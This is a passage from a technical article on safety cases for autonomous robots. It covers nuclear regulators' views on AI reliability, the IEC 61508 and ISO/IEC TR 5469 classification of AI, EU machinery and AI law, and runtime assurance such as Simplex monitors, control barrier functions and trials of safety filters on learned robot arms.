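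The tools for the proof were not ready in 2023. The framework Anderson and Dennis name, MCAPL, is academic software that depends on Java, and they would prefer a language and operating system designed for safety-critical work. They also knew of no tool that could check the actual program and its deadlines together, so they added the watchdog. They thought Method 2 was feasible in the medium term and blamed the delay mainly on missing languages and tools. The gap they report concerns only Method 2, because existing ways of analysing hazards and making claims are enough for a robot with whiskers, however it navigates.

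### What the vote adds

The classifier's vote adds nothing to the claim if the classifier is assumed to fail. In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, published *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, a report on a trial in which regulators and companies discussed two uses of AI. They concluded that where an AI component's failure could have significant consequences, users should assume a failure probability of 1. If the classifier misses every obstacle, the robot can detect only what its ultrasonic sensor picks up. Anderson and Dennis note that at a higher SIL, the safety function may be completely independent of machine learning.

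The vote may still help in the water. A thin cable might return too little sound for the sensor to notice but show up clearly on camera. One report is enough to raise the alarm, so a classifier that stops working cannot stop the sensor from raising it, as it could if both had to agree. ALARP also gives the developer a reason to keep a cheap extra that reduces the real risk, even if nobody can say by how much.

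However, a classifier can also fail by reporting obstacles that aren't there. The paper does not discuss this, and it matters more for steering than for stopping. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the classifier examines ten pictures a second during a five-hour survey and wrongly reports an obstacle in one picture out of 10,000. That makes 18 false alarms per survey. Suppose also that:

- the robot heads for one real obstacle per survey
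- the sensor misses one obstacle in 100, and the classifier catches half of those
- one evasive turn in 1,000 ends in a collision

The classifier then prevents one collision in every 200 surveys, but its false alarms cause about one in every 56, because each sends the robot into an unnecessary turn. Overall, the robot becomes more than twice as likely to hit something. On these figures, the vote reduces collisions only if the classifier raises fewer than five false alarms per survey, or one in 36,000 pictures.

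The designer could require several pictures in a row to show the obstacle, but the warning would then come later. The designer could also let the classifier slow or stop the robot but never steer it. Eighteen needless stops would be a nuisance rather than a hazard, though operators tend to switch off equipment that causes a nuisance, as Anderson and Dennis warn about the whiskers.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), describes the same problem at a power station. In its example, an AI system with no safety function recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then shuts down unnecessarily more often, the reactor shuts down after it, and these unplanned demands wear out the reactor's safety systems.

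### Steering into a second obstacle

Cutting the power works the same way wherever the obstacle is, but steering requires a clear path. The robot therefore has to detect whether the water to its left is clear, as well as the wall ahead. If the classifier provides that information, the safety case relies on the classifier, regardless of what the table of credits contains.

The designer therefore needs the credited sensor to cover every direction the robot may turn, including the water its stern swings through. A suitable rule would be to steer only into a sector that this sensor has recently shown to be clear, and to stop if there is none. At worst, a classifier that raised the alarm continuously would then keep the robot moving around in clear water or stop it.

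The rule-based agent senses again after each action, so it can respond to a second wall that comes into range during the turn. In a corner, it might turn back and forth between two walls. A time limit on the whole evasion would end this by stopping the robot, but a time limit on starting the evasion would not. The watchdog also cannot detect a prompt turn in the wrong direction. Neither the watchdog, the rules nor the proof of the rules would catch a sensor fault that makes a wall look like open water.

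The whiskers would catch that failure if the robot turns slowly enough to stop within their reach. A cautious developer would probably keep them, but the safety case could then rely on the whiskers and treat the steering as a way to trigger them less often. The steering would still benefit the site by leaving fewer robots stranded. To justify the extra cost of making it a safety function, the developer would have to show that stopping is not good enough in this pond. Alternatively, Anderson and Dennis suggest that the comparison of options may include the long-term benefit of trying a prototype, even if the prototype is not the best choice for the immediate job.

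### Whether AI can have a reliability figure

The 2023 trial was a regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators discussed how to justify a technology without anyone applying for approval. One of its two subjects was a robotic glovebox, a sealed enclosure in which robot arms would process highly radioactive material that technicians now handle. In one mode, a person would operate the arms remotely and the AI would push back through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the AI would carry out the task while a person supervised from a distance.

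The participants did not think anyone could yet make a numerical reliability claim for the AI component, and they pointed to earlier failed attempts to give AI a SIL. They did suggest that, for lower reliability claims, many hours of industrial operation by robots containing AI might support the production excellence leg. ONR and the Environment Agency stress that the findings are not formal regulatory positions.

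CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC reached much the same view the following year. They know of no method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and they doubt that testing alone can give significant assurance for most AI systems. A system's integrity may therefore have to come from its architecture. The regulators present these points as considerations, not as requirements or guidance.

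ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) does describe an AI system with a numerical target. The system would inspect X-ray images of welds and find at least 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence. A radiographer would review every image in which the AI found such a defect but only a sample of those it cleared, so the AI would make most of the decisions to pass a weld. The 90% figure is a target taken from current industry practice, and nobody has yet shown that the system meets it, which is one reason it does not contradict the earlier findings. Weld inspection is also only one of several layers of protection, and the target is modest, because a protective function that failed one time in ten would be at the very edge of SIL 1.

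### Protection that does not depend on the AI

The main engineering change the participants identified for the glovebox was to replace it with a containment strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm could exert. The AI could then choose the worst possible movement without causing a leak. A pond robot could get some of the same benefit from a padded hull and propellers too weak to drive it hard into anything. If a collision at full thrust were harmless, preventing damage would not depend on reliable steering decisions.

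CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC generalise the idea. A conventional system can restrict what the AI can command, and if everything within those limits is safe, trust can be based on the limits. They also accept that an AI failure may sometimes be tolerable. In a glovebox, for example, the risk of damage to the containment may be negligible compared with the dose that operators avoid. But if a system acts with little human oversight and could do serious harm, either the AI has to work or something more robust has to deal with its failures.

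Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) describes arrangements similar to the pond robot's. In one, a neural network makes the decisions, and a simpler decision tree or set of rules checks them and can veto any that affect safety. This depends on the machine having a safe state. In another, an AI system shuts down a plant when it detects a problem, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. Adelard notes that false alarms would cause outages, so even with a backup, the AI has to be reasonably reliable to be useful.

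The 2026 sandbox also covered a machine for sorting radioactive waste. As ONR describes it, an AI would pick out particular items by sight, and a gamma detector without any AI would check how radioactive those items are. That check protects against wrong selections, but not against items that the AI overlooks. The AI currently detects about 80% of what it should. The manual process it would replace puts no items in the wrong category, and the aim is for the machine to match that. ONR makes the general point that designers have to deal with missed items by other means, and that making the AI more sensitive increases false alarms.

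### Deployments so far

None of the regulators' reports describes a nuclear site whose safety case credits an AI decision with preventing harm. ONR wrote in 2026 that there were "only limited examples" of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. It found no fundamental reason the sandbox proposals could not fit the existing rules, but whether they meet safety requirements will depend on the detailed design. It also sees signs that a suitable architecture may make it possible to show that some systems containing AI are safe enough. The report is not a formal regulatory position. ONR plans to review after a year how the sandbox's uses of AI have developed.

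Adelard's plan has three overlapping phases. The first is one to two years of research into the gaps, and Adelard places the British nuclear industry early in this phase. In the second, which covers the first one to five years, regulators would accept the first systems with AI components for uses that need only low integrity. Critical systems would come in the third, which may take up to ten years. Adelard recommends starting with systems that have limited control and leaving full autonomy for later. It also suggests that a more detailed structure of claims and evidence might replace the two legs of production excellence and independent confidence building.

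The pond robot's steering might not have to be delayed that long. The three regulators define AI as technologies that can learn from data or experience, and they accept that a system can be autonomous without AI. Under that definition, the agent in Method 2 is not AI, because people write its rules and the rules stay fixed. Its developer would face the usual requirements for safety software and ONR's usual limits for complex systems, with a conventional sensor to supply the data and a stop as a fallback.

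## What standards and regulations allow

A developer who wants to base part of the safety claim on a trained component, and not only on fixed rules like the pond robot's, first has to check whether the functional safety standards permit one. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current, the guidance on artificial intelligence that engineers usually cite is a single table row.

### Artificial intelligence in the 2010 edition

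Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, lists techniques for each stage of development and rates them at each SIL, from highly recommended to not recommended. Its table for software architecture includes a row called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", alongside rows for error-detecting codes and graceful degradation. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, this technique is rated neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at any higher level.

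A developer may use a technique marked "not recommended" but has to give reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The row does not require this at SIL 1, the level for the inspection robot's steering in the earlier specification.

The row also covers less than its title suggests. Fault correction means keeping a system running after something in it goes wrong, for example by estimating a robot's speed from other sensors when a wheel sensor drifts. Detecting a person with a trained network and choosing a turn with a rule-based agent are different tasks. Analog Devices nevertheless treats the row as the standard's guidance on AI in general. It also finds some encouragement in part 7, where IEC describes the technique and says AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system".

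The other rows are a bigger obstacle for a trained component. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, goes through the software tables and considers how each technique applies to AI. Many carry over unchanged, including interface testing, configuration management and retesting after a change. Others apply only to part of the system:

- **Tracing requirements into the software.** If the requirement is to detect every pedestrian, someone has to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. The requirement is easier to trace if it says how many pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a stated tolerance, as some standards for person-detecting sensors do.
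- **Coding standards.** Developers can apply these to the libraries that run a neural network, but it is very difficult to apply them to the trained model.
- **Formal proof.** This works for portions of the code but hardly ever for a whole AI application.
- **Probabilistic testing.** This is possible if the developer sets a target probability and specifies the test set systematically, with unintended behaviour included.

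A developer could therefore justify the AI row to an assessor and still be unable to meet the requirements on specification and verification. The report also states that the level of safety a system must reach does not depend on whether it contains AI.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The technical report's main contribution is a way to classify uses of AI by their role in a safety function and by how well existing methods can deal with them. It covers only protective functions, not measures that make a machine harmless by design, such as the pond robot's padded hull.

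There are six usage levels. The examples here use the inspection robot.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A trained detector stops the robot when it sees a person |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but unable to make its decisions | A trained program reports wear in the bumper switch |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes part of the stopping program |
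| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps write a warning display for an operator |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A trained planner changes how often the bumper has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A trained program reads gauges on an isolated computer |

The technology class depends on what engineers can demonstrate. AI is in class I if they can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards. It is in class II if those standards are not enough but additional methods can show the properties that the safety function needs. It is in class III if nobody knows of methods that would be enough. Together, the level and the class determine what a developer can do:

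| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus further requirements suited to the use | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At every level except D, training has to finish during development, because a model that keeps learning in service stops behaving the way it did when people tested it. This doesn't matter at level D, because the AI has no influence on the safety function.

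One component can contain elements of several classes. The C++ libraries used to run a neural network may be in class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in class II or III. A model fitted to data may be easier to justify if it describes a relationship that science already explains, such as how a robot's stopping distance grows with its speed. Engineers can then check the model against the physics. A component can also change class when someone develops a better method, even if the component stays the same.

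### Four designs in the classification

Existing standards cover a bumper switch used alongside a learned planner, because the switch contains no AI. Separate wiring is not enough to place the planner at level D, because the report gives AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system as an example of level C.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that one approach in 200 comes at an angle the bumper misses. If the planner heads for a pipe once a year, the robot hits one about every 200 years. An update that makes the planner head for a pipe once a week would raise that to about one hit every four years, with the same bumper. To place the planner at level D, the developer would need a guard that is good enough however often the planner makes a mistake. Otherwise the safety case includes a claim about the planner, which nobody knows how to support if the planner is in class III.

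The pond robot's image classifier raises a similar difficulty. Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. A classifier that helps trigger a stop could qualify. If its false alarms make the robot turn unnecessarily, it qualifies only if the developer can show that those turns are safe.

A verified rule-based agent that selects the evasive action is at level A1 because it makes decisions inside the safety function. The report's definition of an AI model includes a logical representation of a process, so written rules can count as AI here, although the nuclear regulators' definition excludes them. This difference has little practical effect. If developers write, review and verify the rules under existing standards, the agent is in class I and those standards apply. The classification does not prevent this work, but the missing tools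 that Anderson and Dennis describe are an obstacle to it.

A learned person detector that triggers a stop is also at level A1. Although the response is always the same, the detector decides when to trigger it. The detector could be in class II if the developer can specify what counts as a person, at what distances and in what light, and then show that it works well enough in those conditions. A detector that has to recognise anyone, anywhere, is harder to move out of class III.

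The hardest design to justify is a learned planner whose steering away from obstacles counts as risk reduction. It is also at level A1, but the evidence has to cover the choice of path as well as obstacle detection. Class III is currently the more realistic classification unless the operating domain is very restricted.

These placements are judgements, because the report presents its table as an example and leaves developers to select the necessary properties case by case. The Norwegian researchers Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) note in their presentation *AI and Functional safety* that the technical report is only informative, but they expect certification bodies to ask for such documents. For AI inside a protective function, they list stages of work that existing functional safety standards do not cover, including preparing data, testing the trained model, watching for changes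 in the input data and deciding when to retrain. They expect AI to be used this way only rarely in the process industries.

### The third edition of IEC 61508 and TS 22440

IEC is adding the technology classes to the standard. Its 2025 draft of part 1 applies to class I software, and to class II software only together with the additional requirements of a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft doesn't list class III as covered. According to a note in the draft, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, so a developer could claim a SIL for the computer that runs a class III planner without claiming one for the planner.

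The draft of part 3, which covers software, was less clear. IEC's scope for it lists classes I, II and III without the condition that part 1 attaches to class II, so a developer who read only part 3 might think that it covered a class III planner. The classification appears to have survived the revision, because IEC's summary of changes for the final version of part 1 still refers to AI as a "software technology class". According to the same summary, the requirements related to AI, human factors and security are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, and the rest is references to guidance elsewhere.

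None of this is in force yet, so the 2010 edition remains the one to follow. IEC gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on parts 1, 2 and 7, and the final text of part 3 reached the formal approval stage in June 2026. The summary of changes for part 2 does not mention AI, but it includes new requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures that would affect any robot whose protection shares components with its navigation.

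The class II route depends on the TS 22440 series. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists is writing it. The series covers the same three uses as the technical report: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Unlike the report, the first part of the series sets requirements, to be used alongside the functional safety standards. The third part gives examples of application, and voting and comments on it closed on 10 April 2026.

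If the third edition comes out before TS 22440, a developer with a class II person detector will be allowed to use the standard but will not have the requirements that this permission depends on. Even after both are published, someone will still have to translate the general requirements for the detector into a specific number of test images, a range of lighting conditions and an acceptable rate of missed people.

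The draft also allows a developer to use a safety case to demonstrate compliance, provided that it shows that all the relevant requirements are met in the intended operating environment. The developer has a good deal of freedom in how to present the evidence, but may not leave out a requirement on the grounds that a neural network cannot meet it.

### EU law on machines with learned safety functions

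Standards describe how to build a safety function, and EU product law determines who has to approve it before the machine is sold. The main law for robots is the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. The version adopted in 2023 applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive.

The regulation lists products that manufacturers may not assess alone. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. A notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, must take part in the assessment. This applies even if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which normally lets it presume that its product complies.

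The law's scope depends largely on the meaning of "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps learning once installed in a factory clearly qualifies. A detector that stops learning before it leaves the manufacturer may not, although its behaviour still comes from machine learning. On a narrow reading, the law would require a notified body to assess only the first detector, which the technical report's table excludes from safety functions anyway. A broader reading would cover both. A rule-based agent falls outside the category on either reading because it uses no machine learning.

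The 2023 text also sets requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at any time. The inspection robot's planner could choose its own way round a crate but could not extend its route into the next building.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

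The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, uses the term "safety component" to help decide which AI systems are high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of that term and the treatment of machinery. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

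The reasons for the new definition are in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the text that Parliament adopted in June. Lawmakers thought the original definition was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. So under the new one, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. Systems intended only for automation, convenience, efficiency or better performance do not.

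This resembles IEC's definition, which also depends on what a function is for, but the legal definition gives more weight to the provider's declaration. Suppose two companies sell the same trained steering software. One describes it as automation that lets a robot finish its rounds faster, and relies on a bumper for protection. The other claims that the steering prevents collisions with people. Only the second company's software fulfils a safety function under the legal definition, even if the first company's robot avoids just as many people. A developer who wants credit for autonomy in a safety case would therefore find it hard to tell a regulator that it is for convenience.

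For machines, the larger change is which law sets the requirements. The AI Act originally applied to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer could face two sets of duties for one component. The Omnibus moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French occupational-safety organisation, explains that the Act's technical obligations can therefore be left out for machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* calls the result a sectoral approach, in which the law for the product also covers the AI inside it.

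The AI Act's dates therefore matter less to a robot manufacturer than they did. The Omnibus postpones the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). Because machinery is in Section B, neither date directly applies the Act's technical duties to a robot's person detector. The manufacturer instead has to prepare for the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027.

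Standards for AI in machinery may not be ready by then. In May 2026, before the final vote, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised that, until standards specific to machinery exist, manufacturers could use those written for the AI Act where they cover the relevant requirements. Until harmonised standards are published, manufacturers have to assess the risks using current technical standards and taking account of the state of science and technology. The notified body would have to judge a learned person detector on the same basis, so it is difficult for a manufacturer to know in advance what evidence will be enough.

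### Industrial robots and aircraft

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2011 edition set one default level of reliability for the safety-related parts of a robot's control system. The 2025 edition is more explicit about individual safety functions and how reliable each must be. Typical examples are the emergency stop, the protective stop when someone enters the work area, and the monitoring of speed and position limits. These functions keep a robot within limits that people set beforehand. None of them requires the robot to decide which way to move to avoid someone, so a developer who wanted evasion to count as a safety function would have to specify a new function and justify its reliability.

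Civil aviation sorts AI by how much of the work people still do. Myklebust and colleagues reproduce three levels from a 2020 roadmap by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 the two work together, and at level 3 the AI operates autonomously. A learned system that points out another aircraft to the pilot would be at level 1, and one that turns the pilot's aircraft by itself would be at level 3.

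EASA guidance from March 2024 covers machine learning at the first two levels. It assumes that training finishes before approval, as does the technical report's rule for safety functions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in use, and favours starting with lower-risk applications. Both regulators are gaining experience before they consider a learned system that acts alone to prevent an accident.

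The aviation levels would put the four robot designs in a different order. A learned detector that stops a robot automatically is easier to specify than a learned planner that steers it, but both act without a person's approval. A planner that only suggests a path to a remote operator would be at a lower aviation level than the automatic detector, even though its task is harder. The operator's approval would be a weak safeguard, however, if the operator had half a second to review the suggestion and could not see the pipe.

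The Omnibus also amends the EU's civil aviation regulation, so aircraft and machinery have separate laws on AI. A manufacturer cannot assume that evidence accepted in one sector will be accepted in the other.

### Permission and an accepted method of proof

None of these rules bans autonomy from safety functions in general, though some individual standards forbid AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for a justification, the draft third edition allows class II software under certain conditions, and the Machinery Regulation allows learned safety components with an independent assessment. Where the rules address learning directly, they most readily allow components that stop learning before anyone relies on them.

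Standards that permit a conventional technology usually also describe how to show that it is safe. A manufacturer of bumper switches, for example, can follow a standard, run the tests it describes and give the results to an assessor who has seen many like them. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British professional body for engineers, finds no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI. Developers therefore have to make alternative safety arguments, working from first principles where there is no established practice. The IET also recommends caution where the consequences could be severe and warns that following its guidance alone may not satisfy the law.

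This affects the four designs differently. The bumper already has an accepted method. The rule-based agent can use formal proof, a technique listed in IEC's software tables, but its developer still has to find suitable tools and show that the sensor data are sound. TS 22440 may soon provide requirements for the person detector, though the developer and assessor will have to agree on what performance is good enough. A notified body could legally examine the learned planner's safety case now, but neither it nor the developer would have an accepted test for whether the planner chooses a safe path often enough.

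## Monitors and backup controllers around an untrusted decision-maker

There is no accepted way to show that a learned planner chooses safe paths often enough, so a developer may prefer not to claim that it does. The planner still drives the robot, but a simpler program monitors it and takes over when necessary, and the safety case relies only on that program. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The pond robot's whiskers work on the same principle, but they act only on contact, whereas a runtime monitor predicts a collision and acts before it happens.

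In their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that the proof covers only the part that takes over from the planner, so it gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and developers don't have to repeat it after every planner update. They add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in safety, not replace the need for some confidence in the planner. The planner's mistakes still determine how often the monitor has to act.

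### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha summed up in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. In Simplex, an untrusted controller, such as a learned planner, does the robot's ordinary work. A trusted backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking. A monitor selects which of the two controls the robot.

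The monitor's decision depends on the difference between admissible and recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines. An admissible state satisfies every safety constraint now. A recoverable state is one from which the backup can keep the machine admissible from now on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but not recoverable because it cannot brake in time.

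In each cycle, the parts work as follows:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where the machine could be by the next cycle if it carries out the command.
3. If the machine would still be in a recoverable state, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the monitor discards the command and gives control to the backup.

The machine never reaches an inadmissible state, however bad the planner's commands are, because it starts in a recoverable state and each cycle either leaves it in one or switches to a backup controller that can keep it in one.

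The designer must also decide when the planner gets control back. In a latched system, as Hobbs and colleagues call it, the backup keeps control until a release condition holds, such as an operator's reset. In an unlatched system, the planner resumes control as soon as the state is safe again. If a crate blocked its path, an unlatched robot might alternate between braking and creeping forward, while a latched one would stay stopped until an operator reset it.

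Simplex protects only against faults in the untrusted controller. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes, the guarantee holds only if the backup and the monitor run correctly. If all three programs share a computer, one crash can stop them all. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the backup and the monitor on a dedicated chip, separate from the processor that runs the untrusted controller. It also lists earlier uses of Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

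### Stopping distance and sensing range

Suppose the plant-room inspection robot drives at 1 m/s. It needs 0.3 seconds from the monitor's order until the brakes take effect, and then it slows at 2 m/s². If *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *b* the braking rate, its stopping distance is:

*v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*b* = 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 m

At 1 m/s, the robot is in a recoverable state if the nearest pipe is at least 0.55 m ahead. At 0.50 m, the state is unrecoverable, although the robot hasn't touched anything.

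The monitor needs an extra margin because it checks only at intervals. A common technique, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one cycle. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, and the planner commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² when the pipe is 0.70 m away. One cycle later, the robot would be about 0.60 m away and moving at 1.1 m/s, and it would need 0.63 m to stop. The monitor must reject the command, even though the robot could still stop with room to spare from its current position.

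Now suppose the sensor detects pipes reliably only within 0.40 m. The monitor can't brake for a pipe the sensor hasn't detected, so the robot must always be able to stop within that distance. If we ignore the margin for the checking interval, solving 0.3*v* + *v*²/4 = 0.40 gives a speed limit of 0.8 m/s. The limit applies even in an empty corridor. A better sensor would raise the limit, which doesn't depend on the planner.

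The robot needs more room to stop for a person than for a pipe, because the person may be walking toward it. A technician approaching at 1.4 m/s covers 1.12 m in the 0.8 seconds the robot takes to stop from 1 m/s. The monitor would have to detect her at 1.67 m for the robot to be stationary when she reaches it.

### Variations on Simplex

In a doer/checker design, the doer produces a command or a path, and a checker built to a higher integrity level accepts or rejects it. The checker may respond to a bad output by simply shutting the doer down, so the only backup is a power cut. This is cheaper than a full Simplex system but works only where shutting down is safe.

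ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, applies runtime assurance to aircraft systems with functions too complex for conventional verification. It allows more than one recovery function. For example, a drone might need one function to climb away from rising ground and another to turn back at the edge of its permitted area. The monitor must then choose the right function.

The technical report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards describes three architectural patterns for systems that contain AI: backup, supervision with limits, and redundancy. The backup pattern is close to Simplex. If a detector finds a problem in the AI's inputs, outputs or internal signals, a conventional controller takes over or the power is switched off. Checking outputs against a known boundary is well established, but it is hard to check reliably whether an input such as a camera picture resembles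 the training data, because small changes to a picture can alter a network's answer. The AI's confidence is a poor guide, since classifiers can be confident when they are wrong.

Under supervision with limits, the AI stays in control, but a conventional function restricts what it can command. According to the report, simple limits can leave the AI behaving just like the limiter. For example, a fixed limit of 0.2 m/s would let the inspection robot stop within 7 cm, but it would make a fast, skilful planner pointless. A limit that depends on the distance to the nearest object reduces performance much less.

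Redundancy means that several AI components do the same job and vote. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation on a draft of the report, reserve it for cases where nobody knows of a safe backup or safe limits. Redundancy gives the weakest support for a safety claim because the components can all miss the same thing, such as people in dark clothing. The report therefore recommends different teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors.

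*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup controller while the machine runs, so the backup need not be proven safe in advance and can itself be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. The safety claim then depends on the checks and on the model used to predict the aircraft's motion.

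### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor leaves the planner alone until the last safe moment and then overrides it completely. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. It is a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. For the inspection robot at distance *d* from a pipe, a suitable choice is the distance to spare after an emergency stop:

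*h* = *d* − *v* × *t* − *v*² / 2*b*

Let *u* be the acceleration that the planner requests, with negative values for braking. As the robot approaches the pipe, *d* falls at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the rate *u*, so *h* changes at this rate:

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *u* × (*t* + *v*/*b*)

(The *t* in the brackets is still the 0.3-second reaction time.) The barrier condition is that this rate must never be below −*αh*, where *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. Rearranging gives the condition on the control input:

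*u* ≤ (*αh* − *v*) / (*t* + *v*/*b*)

In words, the robot may use up its spare distance, but only at a rate in proportion to how much remains. As *h* approaches zero, the permitted rate of loss does too, so *h* never becomes negative. With *α* = 1 per second and the robot moving at 1 m/s, the condition gives these limits:

| Distance to the pipe | Spare distance *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
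|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.45 m | 0.56 m/s² |
| 1.55 m | 1.00 m | 0 (hold speed or slow down) |
| 1.00 m | 0.45 m | −0.69 m/s² |
| 0.55 m | 0 | −1.25 m/s² |

The brakes can decelerate the robot at 2 m/s², so a robot that starts far enough away can always comply. Doubling *α* would let it hold 1 m/s until it was 1.05 m away, but it would then have to brake harder.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, give the general condition, which includes an extra term for moving obstacles. A safety filter applies this condition by sending the motors the permitted command closest to the planner's. On a robot arm, the command has to satisfy the condition at many points along the arm at once, and sometimes no command does.

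### Trials on arms with learned policies

Several recent trials tested such filters on robot arms controlled by learned policies. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *VLSA* (2025) describes a filter that leaves the model unchanged. One module identifies the most critical obstacle, and a barrier function corrects any movement that would hit it. This filter serves as a baseline for later ones.

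*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that can slow or stop the arm but never moves it off the planned path. Before each movement, the filter checks that the arm could still stop safely. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) used a barrier function to protect an object in the workspace from the gripper, wrist and forearm. Wilkinson and colleagues covered the whole arm and whatever it was holding.

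| Trial | Unsafe outcomes, without and with the filter | Tasks completed, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, real arm beside people, 30 runs per policy and task | Unsafe 56% of the time; 0% | 79%; 80% |
| Agarwal, simulated arm, mostly moving hazards | Collision in 65.6% of runs; 27.3% | 62.9%; 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm, 16 runs each way | 11 contacts; 3 contacts | 13 runs; 11 runs |
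| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulated arm, 1,600 runs | Collision in 76.9% of runs; 8.8% | 49.1%; 55.5% |

The results in the table can't be used to rank the filters, because the tasks and the definitions of "unsafe" differ. In Agarwal's simulation, moving the protected object by a millimetre counts as a collision. Römer and colleagues had a robot arm sort blocks next to a person, take a block from someone's hand and put a fork into a mouth. In the sorting task, the arm had to be stationary before any contact. In the other two, they allowed contact below an energy limit, which was a thousandth of a joule for the fork. They used a printed face for the feeding runs counted in the results and tried the filter on a real person separately.

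On average, the filters did little to reduce task completion, and Wilkinson and colleagues attribute part of their gain to avoiding collisions that would have ended the task. But in one of their four groups of tasks, completion fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the policy kept trying to pick up objects that the filter prevented it from touching. Agarwal found that, with stationary hazards, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

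How a filter intervenes also affects whether the robot finishes its task. In Römer and colleagues' sorting task, the arm completed the task in 43% of runs with a barrier filter and 80% with their own filter. The barrier filter pushed the arm sideways into positions that no human demonstration had covered, and the policy often could not recover. Braking along the path avoids this, but it can't get the arm past an object that stays in the way. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work.

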